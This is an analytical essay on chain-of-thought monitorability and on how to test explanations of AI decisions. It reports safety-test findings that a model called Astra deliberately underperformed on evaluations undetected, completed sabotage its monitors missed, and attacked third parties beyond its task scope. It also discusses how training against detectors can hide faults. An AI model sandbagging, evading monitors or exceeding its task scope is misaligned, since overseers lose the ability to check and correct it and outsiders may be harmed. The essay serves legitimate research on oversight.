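A language model grades legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. For coverage, 0 means the text has none of the necessary steps, 2 means several important ones are missing, and 4 means it has them all. A chain of thought written in Chinese in answer to an English question scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage. To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains of thought, for example by swapping in nonsense words or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as expected.

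They then graded five models on difficult problems the models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 99 per cent on both measures. Qwen3 235B scored lowest, with about 97 per cent for legibility and 95 for coverage. So in 2025 people could apparently read nearly all the reasoning these problems required. But a high coverage score means only that the text contains a route to the answer, and the model may have taken a different one. The test also didn't involve models trying to hide anything.

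Monitorability is a broader property, the degree to which observers can identify relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what they can see. Baker's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores it by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but leaves no good behaviour alone, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code for this score and most of OpenAI's test data, so other developers can report the score too.

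### More computation between words

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes any text. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the report relied on an anonymous source and that OpenAI did not deny it. The design is attractive because, as Understanding AI explains, a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory.

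If the model runs its L layers r times for each token, a calculation of S steps needs at least

S / (L × r)

passes. In the earlier example, running the 100 layers twice cuts the minimum from ten passes to five, and from nine written tokens to four. Running them ten times leaves a single pass and no intermediate text at all. The same calculation takes place, but there is less of it to read.

For any one task, there is a definite number of loops at which the model no longer has to write out its reasoning. But tasks need different numbers of steps. Going from one loop to two lets the model do tasks of 100 to 200 steps without writing, while a task of 5,000 steps still requires it. As the number of loops rises, the share of tasks that require written reasoning falls gradually.

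More radical designs pass a model's activations from one token to the next without turning them into words. Korbak and colleagues warned that such a model might not need to put any of its reasoning into words. Davies and Bearman say nobody has confirmed that any leading commercial model works this way.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's monitors missed. The company saw no evidence of coded reasoning and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

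OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control its own chain of thought. In such a test, a model might have to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Models used to be very bad at this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 once broke such a rule, wrote "Oops", and then broke it four more times. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in September, with chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

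An independent test cited by Understanding AI found that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable completed 20 per cent of a set of tasks, Astra would complete about 68 per cent.

But OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it was more likely to respect security boundaries and stay within the scope of its task. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

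The two findings are hard to combine because fewer flags could reflect either better behaviour or worse detection. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves seriously in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these, giving 18 flags. Astra, flagged half as often, gets nine. Astra then misbehaved ten times if the monitor still catches 90 per cent, but 20 times, as often as Sol, if it catches only 45 per cent. There is no evidence that detection fell this far in ordinary use, and monitors can also look at actions. But if flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a low count becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour as the chain of thought becomes less informative.

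Tests by the AI Security Institute also qualify the finding of better alignment. In a simulated environment, Astra attacked third parties outside its task, through software they depended on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions defined the scope more explicitly. Financial Express reports that Astra often acknowledged the scope in its written reasoning and went beyond it anyway. So people can still learn something important from written reasoning, even Astra's.

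OpenAI's next release continued the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, though the two models did about equally well on most alignment tests.

### Which stages of development make it worse?

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published a study of where the decline comes from. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and fourteen colleagues, tracks two properties through development: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought when it writes one.

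Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Better pretraining lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, as do some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can make it better at controlling the reasoning it does write, as can training on text from other models. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as developers scale them up.

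The finding about reinforcement learning differs from an earlier one in the March study that The Decoder describes, where one form of reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their chain of thought by more than a factor of ten. Both results may be correct, since the effect could depend on the model, the tasks or the kind of reward. If so, it would be hard to write a general rule about which training methods are safe for monitorability.

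Pachocki and colleagues call their two properties imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can alter its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors. So a rise in control from 16 to 61 per cent does not mean that monitors miss nearly four times as much.

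The link with pretraining matters most for the dispute, because every developer tries to improve pretraining. OpenAI measures pretraining by log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This means the typical probability rose from about 40 to 47 per cent.

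Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that this score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about one year at the recent rate, and would have taken nearly seven at the earlier one. The change may be partly an artefact. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

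The same post points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most progress in that time came from further training and written reasoning. Chains of thought may therefore be readable partly because pretraining had stalled. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better pretraining scores are consistently better at working without written reasoning. If that is right, monitorability would probably have declined in 2026 even without recurrent depth.

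### The dispute over a red line

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the first report about Astra's design, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Hashim, critics who saw any such step as "crossing the Rubicon" want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance.

This argument can hold even if Astra itself does little harm. Each extra loop makes a model cheaper or more capable, but only slightly harder to monitor. A company that has accepted two loops has no obvious reason to refuse three, and its competitors may feel they have to follow. A limit of zero is easier to agree on and check than any other limit, just as a total alcohol ban for pilots would be easier to enforce than a limit they could dispute.

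Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring and had kept the design within limits. He said the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 could do little reasoning without writing it down, so Astra should still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

His figure is relevant because depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can take between written words. But it doesn't show how well the model uses those steps. GPT-4 may have used 50 layers for something a better-trained model does in ten. Astra's much improved results without a chain of thought suggest that depth alone is a poor guide.

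However, the November study counts against blaming loops alone. A rule against loops would still permit better pretraining, and it would let a company build an ordinary model with twice as many layers, which would allow just as many steps between words. A rule against anything that reduces monitorability, taken literally, might rule out almost every improvement to a base model.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, have asked for something close to this broader rule. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, they wrote that companies should not proceed with developments that further decrease monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. OpenAI had dismissed the three around the start of October for mishandling sensitive information, an account they dispute. Under their request, a company that found another reliable way to oversee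 its models would be free to let the text become less readable.

Greenblatt, Pachocki and all three former employees had put their names to the 2025 joint paper, which recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper set no red line, and it accepted that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile for a large gain in alignment. OpenAI published its results for Astra, but its critics can reasonably argue that Astra's loss of monitorability was not small, and that a cheaper or more capable model is not the kind of benefit the paper described.

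### Proposals for disclosure

Whatever rule companies adopt, outsiders need to know whether monitorability is falling. Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring depends on five conditions, and propose that developers report one indicator for each:

1. The model needs a chain of thought for complex reasoning. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to the text and to details of the architecture.
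2. People can read the text. Developers would report a legibility score.
3. The text reflects the computation. Developers would report results from a range of faithfulness tests.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour. Developers would report the share that escapes it.
5. Reading the text adds something. Developers would compare monitors that see it with monitors that see only actions.

They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports all five indicators, though at least one company has reported each indicator. The fifth would have flagged a result like the AI Security Institute's, where the text made the monitor perform worse. Disclosure would also show whether a decline is limited to OpenAI. Google DeepMind has already said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative.

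Reporting can expose mistakes that outsiders would otherwise miss. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded several models' chains of thought during training, which might teach a model to write what the grader rewards. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

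However, companies can disclose a problem and carry on. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI drew much criticism for Astra's results but released the model anyway. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) goes beyond disclosure by calling for shared safety standards based partly on pretraining scores. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, he wants the industry to set a first limit on development and state what developers must achieve before they pass it. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

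This is also a red line, though it applies to a model's general ability instead of its design. It would cover better pretraining, which a ban on loops would miss. But the score doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, and companies that use different data and tokens can't easily compare their scores. It also measures monitorability only indirectly. draganover's proposal would help with this last problem by having all leading developers publish how their pretraining scores relate to the length of task their models can do without a chain of thought.

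### Line, slope or design choice?

So far, the evidence fits a steep rise in models' control over their text better than a sudden break. The success rate rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra, about an eightfold increase in the odds of success, but the odds had already risen about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI says that OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra, so the steep rise apparently began before the change of architecture. Three models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the results measure an ability rather than harm that people failed to prevent.

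The loss also seems reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable and gave them extra training that rewarded text for being informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three. Informativeness can be measured in bits. Suppose a lending model approves half of all applicants. A reader who can't predict its decision lacks one bit of information. If the text lets her predict the decision correctly nine times in ten, it has supplied about 0.53 bits.

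Researchers had deliberately made these test models less monitorable, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model like Astra. A misleading chain of thought can also earn the reward. One that attributes every refusal to low income lets a reader predict the refusals perfectly, even if the model was really using birthplace. But the result suggests that developers can influence how much people learn from the chain of thought.

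They can also use more computing power to get readable text. Inc. Russia mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation. So monitorability is partly a design choice, and the extra computation it requires will probably grow as better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning.

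The slope has no natural break at the first loop, so anyone who wants a line there has to defend it as a rule that companies can agree on and check. The necessity argument suggests that a better place for the line is where a model becomes able to plan and carry out a given harm without text, because written reasoning offers strong protection only against harms that a model cannot plan without writing. A model might pass this point for simple sabotage years before it does for an elaborate plan. OpenAI's belief that evasion is largely limited to tasks with less reasoning implies that Astra has not passed it for the most demanding harms.

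So far this rests mainly on the company's own tests. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access for a first round of assessments. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess several claims, including that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable.

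## What would an explanation method have to achieve?

Apollo Research and OpenAI's other outside assessors can test the company's claims only if somebody has decided which results would count against them. Methods for explaining automated decisions need tests of this kind too. The arguments about a threshold suggest five requirements:

- *Faithfulness* means that an explanation names what really produced the output.
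- *Coverage* means that the method accounts for enough of the system's decisions, or enough of the computation behind one decision.
- *Usability* means that people who have the explanation can do something better than people who don't.
- *Speed* means that the explanation arrives while people can still prevent the harm.
- *Stability* means that the method keeps working when developers train a model to do well on it.

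How strict each requirement should be depends on what the explanation is for. Besold and Uckelman give the example of someone who asks why a car is red. They could be told that it reflects light of about 625 to 740 nanometres, that its owner likes red, or that the dealer had no other colour. All three answers may be true, but a pupil in a physics lesson and a friend of the owner want different ones.

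A refused loan applicant needs reasons that she can act on or dispute. They have to be true of her own case, but she can probably wait a few days for them. An employee who oversees the system needs warning in time to act, and can tolerate a crude explanation and some false alarms. A developer who claims that a system is safe needs evidence that it lacks dangerous tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive people. A perfect explanation of one decision hardly supports that claim, because such a tendency might affect only other decisions.

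### Changing the named cause

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her short credit history was the main reason for her score of 0.794. To test this, someone can lengthen the history in her file, change nothing else and run the system again. The tester should write down the expected result beforehand, such as a score below the bank's limit. If the score stays near 0.79, the explanation is unfaithful or at least incomplete. The altered file also has to be realistic. A 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history resembles nobody in the training data, so the system's response to her reveals little about real applicants.

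Researchers test explanations of a network's internal workings in the same way, by changing activations. One successful change is weaker evidence than it looks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this with a small language model that had to choose the right capital city from two options. Yavuz zeroed the 12 units that seemed to matter most, and the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers shrank by 27 per cent. Zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the chosen units the values they had taken for other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The units were about equally active whatever the question, so the model needed them, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. From the first test alone, many researchers would conclude that the units held knowledge about capitals.

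Yavuz also used questions with an intermediate step. The answer to one was "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, and the model had to identify the main character, Simba, to reach it. When Yavuz set 12 units to the values they had when the model was asked only who the main character was, the model answered "Simba". In one model, four of the 12 units were enough. Across three models, the whole group could reverse the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two groups with no unit in common could each do it alone. So it would be wrong to call any one group *the* cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among the common gaps between evidence and claim, where researchers find a circuit that produces a behaviour and then write as if no other circuit could.

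The test can also miss a real cause, because another part of the network sometimes takes over when the tester removes it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem and recommends a further control. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain activity that seemed to match the emotions in the pictures, because they made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Many explanation methods likewise give plausible results for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A tester can therefore also run the method on a random network of the same design, and credit the method only with what it finds in the trained network beyond that.

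Researchers can also score a circuit too generously. A strict test keeps only the connections that the explanation names and disables the rest, while a lenient one keeps every outgoing connection from any part of the network that the circuit uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

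### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. If x is the applicant's file and f is the system, the usual aim is to find a new file x′ that makes

d(x, x′) as small as possible, given that f(x′) = "approve",

where d measures how different two files are.

Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of yearly income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt, and approves anyone with at least 20 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £8,000 has 30 − 16 = 14 points. She would have got the loan with £6,000 more income or £3,000 less debt. Paying off debt is the smaller change in pounds but the larger one in percentages, because her debts would have to fall by 37.5 per cent and her income rise by only 20 per cent. Which explanation she gets therefore depends on the distance measure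 d, and the lender would do better to offer her both.

The bank can find a counterfactual explanation without looking inside the system, and can check it by running the system on the changed file. But the applicant doesn't learn the rule, and a change in her file may not match any change she can make in her life. If she takes a better-paid job, her income goes up, but her time with her current employer goes back to zero, and the system may count that against her.

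So a bank should also test whether the advice works for people who follow it. If 100 applicants do what the bank suggested and only 60 get the loan, the advice was poor, even though every suggestion was correct in theory. Some of the other 40 may have been refused because the bank retrained the system in the meantime. It could deal with this by promising to honour its advice for, say, six months.

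### When methods disagree about one decision

Many methods give each factor a score for how much it contributed to a decision. These scores can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a missed payment or a credit history of less than two years, and an applicant has both problems. Here are three reasonable ways to score them:

- Correct one problem at a time in her file. She is still refused because of the other, so each problem scores 0.
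- Start with an applicant who has neither problem and add one. Either is enough for a refusal, so each scores 1.
- Add the problems one after the other, give the credit to whichever causes the refusal, and average over both orders. Each scores ½.

The zeros and the ones measure different things. The zeros correctly show that the applicant can't get the loan by fixing only one problem, but if she sees only those scores, she might think that her missed payment did no harm. A regulator can see from the ones that a missed payment is enough for a refusal, and may consider that too harsh. A bank that reports a score should therefore say what the score measures.

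Other disagreements do come from faults in the methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the evidence on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a network's prediction. Some maps still look convincing after researchers have randomised the network's weights. Small changes to the image can alter a map greatly, and people can manipulate the map without changing the network's prediction. The paper also cites a proof that no method of scoring factors can meet all the intuitive requirements across a broad range of models.

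People can find out which kind of disagreement they have by comparing what each method predicts about the same change. If one method implies that correcting the missed payment will reverse the refusal and another implies that it won't, they can correct it and see whether the decision changes.

### 45,543 accounts of one tiny network

Even if everybody asks the same question and uses a strict test, more than one explanation may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to examine exhaustively. The network had two inputs and two middle layers of three units each, and it computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

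There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. For example, both of these are correct:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The first formula includes a step that checks whether both inputs are 1, and the second does not. They give the same output for every input but describe different processes.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits within the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as simple logical operations, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

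Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to about 910,000 when the middle layers grew from two units each to five. Networks that had to learn several operations at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The problem might therefore be less severe for large language models, which do many things at once. But the number of interpretations stopped falling significantly after four operations, and a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

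### An algorithm for every network

Méloux and colleagues tested their algorithms by swapping activations. They ran the network on one input but replaced some of its activations with those from a second input. They then checked whether the algorithm gave the same output when the matching step took its value from the second input. This test requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Most researchers allow only simple maps, such as a rotation, which amounts to looking at the same activations from a different angle.

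*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test requires simple maps. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that can do the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable.

In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even networks that could not do the task passed. The task was to read a sentence in which one person gives something to another and name the person who receives it. Language models with random weights can't do this, but with a complicated enough map, they matched an algorithm for the task in 100 per cent of the swapping tests. The map itself had apparently learned the task. Similarly, someone with a long enough codebook could decode a message from a page of random characters,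 because the codebook would contain the message.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but do not think it makes the approach empty. They allow that a network might implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but that doesn't make them all good explanations, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't seen.

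One example is a child who looks at two pairs of pictures and says whether the pairs match, meaning that both show identical pictures or both show different ones. A possible explanation is that she judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. If so, and if she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when the experimenter replaces a pair of faces with a pair of arrows. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. An explanation that relies on an elaborate map would probably fail such a test, because the map has no connection to how the system treats new inputs.

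One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply. A map they tested did badly on names that were not in its training data. They too conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role, so the two papers largely agree about the remedy. But they leave open how complicated a map may be, and a tester who tries enough maps may find one that also passes on the new cases by chance.

### Does it matter which explanation is right?

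Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation does not have to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the system. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that comparing explanations at all requires accepting some non-uniqueness. To compare two networks, people have to choose a level of detail, and the same circuit can have a different interpretation at each level. If any level were allowed, they could describe both networks as "input goes in, output comes out", and any two networks with the same outputs would count as working the same way.

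The reply is convincing when the competing explanations predict the same results for anything the user might do. A developer repairing the XOR network can use either of two explanations if both correctly predict the effects of every repair she is considering. The reply is less convincing when the explanations differ on something important, such as whether a model planned a deception before it answered. If no available test can show which is right, a company shouldn't rely on the one it prefers.

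Bayat Makou and colleagues found a case in which the differences were harmless. They extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a word from earlier in a text, searching separately with common and rare words. Connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The search had apparently found different versions of one mechanism.

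*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less harmless case. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would write the same documentation. The study tested GPT-2 small, a small, old language model, with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. In about half of them, the tool found no acceptable circuit. The other 7,561 each produced a short formal statement about where in the model the behaviour came from and how widely it was spread. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of these combinations, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mostly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28 per cent, attributed it to a small circuit mostly in the late layers.

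Part of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits, so the tool had found something real. Mahale also checked whether the circuits were different versions of one mechanism, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, but they behaved alike barely more often than by chance.

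Both studies cover small models and narrow tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words, while Mahale changed the analyst's settings. A regulator therefore can't assume that two different circuits contradict each other, or that they don't. It could ask two teams to explain the same system independently, using settings they fixed in advance, and then to predict the system's decisions in the same new cases. If both teams predict correctly, the difference between their circuits probably doesn't matter for the regulator's purpose.

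### Coverage and prediction

Researchers should measure a method's coverage on a random sample of decisions, including those for which it gives no answer. If they choose their own examples, as Anthropic's researchers did for their attribution graphs, they may pick the easy ones.

An overall coverage figure can also hide poor coverage of mistakes, which matter most. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and its method explains 900 of the refusals. If only 10 of those 900 are wrongful, the method explains 90 per cent of all refusals but only 20 per cent of the mistakes. This could easily happen, because the unusual files that the system gets wrong may also be the ones the method fails to explain. The bank can check by planting different kinds of mistakes and reporting coverage separately for each kind.

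To test usability, researchers can divide people at random into two groups, give only one of them explanations of some past decisions, and ask both to predict new ones. If the group with explanations gets 85 per cent right and the other gets 70, the explanations have taught people something about the system. The new cases need to include surprising ones, because if the system refuses 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always guesses "refused" will be right 80 per cent of the time without understanding the system.

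A third group could receive explanations of other decisions. If this group does as well as the group with the real explanations, something other than the content must have helped, such as spending longer on each file. Asking people whether an explanation is clear is a much weaker test, because they may find a false one clear. The factor scores that Buijsman discusses did not pass the prediction test.

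Researchers could judge an explanation given to a loan applicant by whether she finds the mistake in her file or picks a change that gets her the loan. Her ability to predict the bank's decisions is not the right measure, because she doesn't need to know how the bank will treat other people.

### Warning in time

An overseer needs to know which decisions to examine, and even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is harmful, and a method flags 90 per cent of the harmful decisions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 decisions:

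- 100 are harmful, and the method flags 90 of them and misses 10.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the method flags 2 per cent of them, which is 1,998.

The staff get 2,088 alarms, of which 90 are right. That is about 4 per cent.

The method may still be very useful. Employees would have to read about 23 files to find one harmful decision, instead of about 1,000 without it. At ten minutes a file, checking all the alarms would take 348 hours, which a large bank could spare. But employees who find that 96 out of 100 alarms are false may stop reading the files carefully. For half the alarms to be right, the method could flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of the harmless decisions.

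The bank could run a second check on the flagged decisions. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave 81 correct alarms and about 40 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. But the bank would now miss 19 harmful decisions instead of 10. The gain would be smaller if the two checks tended to make the same mistakes.

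An alarm that is right 4 per cent of the time gives someone good reason to look at an applicant's file, but it is far too unreliable to justify accusing the applicant of fraud.

The warning must also come before the harm is irreversible, which is Wiener's condition. To measure speed, a bank can plant a fault without telling its staff and time how long they take to notice, understand and correct it. This time includes both running the method and interpreting its output, and an employee may need a week to interpret an explanation that a computer produces in a second.

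### Showing that something is absent

A safety claim is usually a claim that some kind of failure is very rare or never happens. Suppose testers check 300 independent cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no failures in 300 checks is about 5 per cent. So testers who find none in 300 checks can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n checks without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

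This is a weak guarantee for a system that makes many decisions. At 100,000 decisions a year, a failure rate just under 1 per cent allows nearly 1,000 failures. Testers would need about 3,000 checks without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. The 1 per cent limit also assumes that testers recognise every failure they meet. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2 per cent.

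The result applies only to cases like those the testers checked. Suppose the system fails whenever a file contains a certain combination of facts, which occurs in 1 file in 1,000. There is about a 74 per cent chance that 300 random files include none. The testers' upper limit of 1 per cent would still be correct, but if a large employer changed its payroll format and the combination became common, the failure rate could rise far above it. The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test, because it may then behave differently than it does in use.

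A good explanation could rule out an influence without testing a sample of applicants. If someone shows that no path leads from the birthplace field to the score, then the field can't affect any applicant's score. But they would have to check every path, since one overlooked path would invalidate the argument. The argument also covers only the field itself. The system might still infer birthplace from names or addresses, which would need a separate argument.

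For large models, nobody has an account complete enough for an argument of this kind. A developer can combine weaker evidence, such as tests that found no failure in varied conditions and a method that finds most planted faults, but should then claim only that the failure is probably rare in the conditions it tested. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one failure could do.

### Training against the method

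Developers want to use a good explanation method to improve their models. If a bank finds that its system gives applicants lower scores if they were born abroad, it may penalise the system in training whenever birthplace appears in the explanation. The system might then stop treating these applicants differently, or it might learn to use their postcodes instead and refuse the same people with an explanation that looks more acceptable.

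Retraining models until they pass a test can make a pass much weaker evidence of safety, even if the test itself doesn't change. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous fault, and a method detects 90 of them with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 90, 910 models remain and 10 of them are faulty, or 1.1 per cent. If the developer instead retrains the 90 until the method no longer flags them, and this removes the fault in half of them but only hides it in the rest, all 1,000 models pass and 55 of them are faulty, or 5.5 per cent.

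There is already evidence that people can manipulate explanations and the scores used to grade them. Besides the work on saliency maps, Mahale cites Hsia and colleagues, who showed that two common measures of an explanation's quality can rise without any change in the explanations or the model's predictions. These results don't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

To test a method's stability, researchers could take models with known faults, train them to avoid setting off the method's alarms, and then check the models' behavior to see whether the faults remain. In the bank's case, they would compare the model's decisions for applicants who differ in birthplace and in everything that tends to go with it, including postcode. A developer can also keep one method out of training and use it only for final checks. But if the developer keeps changing the model until it passes,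 the developer is in effect training against that method too.

### AI systems that explain AI systems

People could not apply these tests by hand to everything in a large model. A person who spent one minute labelling each of the 30 million features in Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. An AI system could write all the labels, read long records and suggest experiments, which would help with coverage and speed.

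There is less evidence that its explanations would be accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced written descriptions of activations that helped AI agents find a planted fault, but they did not measure in that test how many of the descriptions were true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that explanations written by language models are often unfaithful, because many plausible accounts fit the same behaviour.

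The longer an explanation is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each sentence has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, an explanation of ten sentences has about a 60 per cent chance of being right throughout.

One way to measure an explanation's accuracy is to give it to a second AI system and test whether it helps that system predict what the first will do in new cases. It is practical to repeat this test millions of times, but the second system may be able to use an explanation that no person could follow. If the second system is closely related to the one that produced the explanation, the two may also share false assumptions. People therefore have to take the test as well, at least on a sample.

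People who find the AI's explanations convincing may only have learned to trust it. Researchers could test for this by showing them a mixture of true and false explanations. People who accept 95 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones are mostly trusting the AI, while people who accept 95 per cent of the true ones and only 20 per cent of the false ones can judge for themselves. An AI with a good record may deserve trust, but an overseer who only trusts it can't correct it when it is wrong.

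People can check some of an AI explainer's claims without needing another system to explain the explainer. Mathematicians can already use Lean to check a proof from any source, but there is no such general checker for explanations, so people have to test claims one at a time. If an AI says that an applicant's birthplace added 0.2 to her score, the bank can change the birthplace and see what happens to the score, however the AI arrived at the claim. There is no obvious experiment to test the claim that the system "was trying to be cautious". An AI explainer is therefore most useful when it has to state its explanations as predictions. People could then test a random sample of 300, and if all of them were right, they would have reason to think that fewer than about 1 in 100 similar predictions were wrong.
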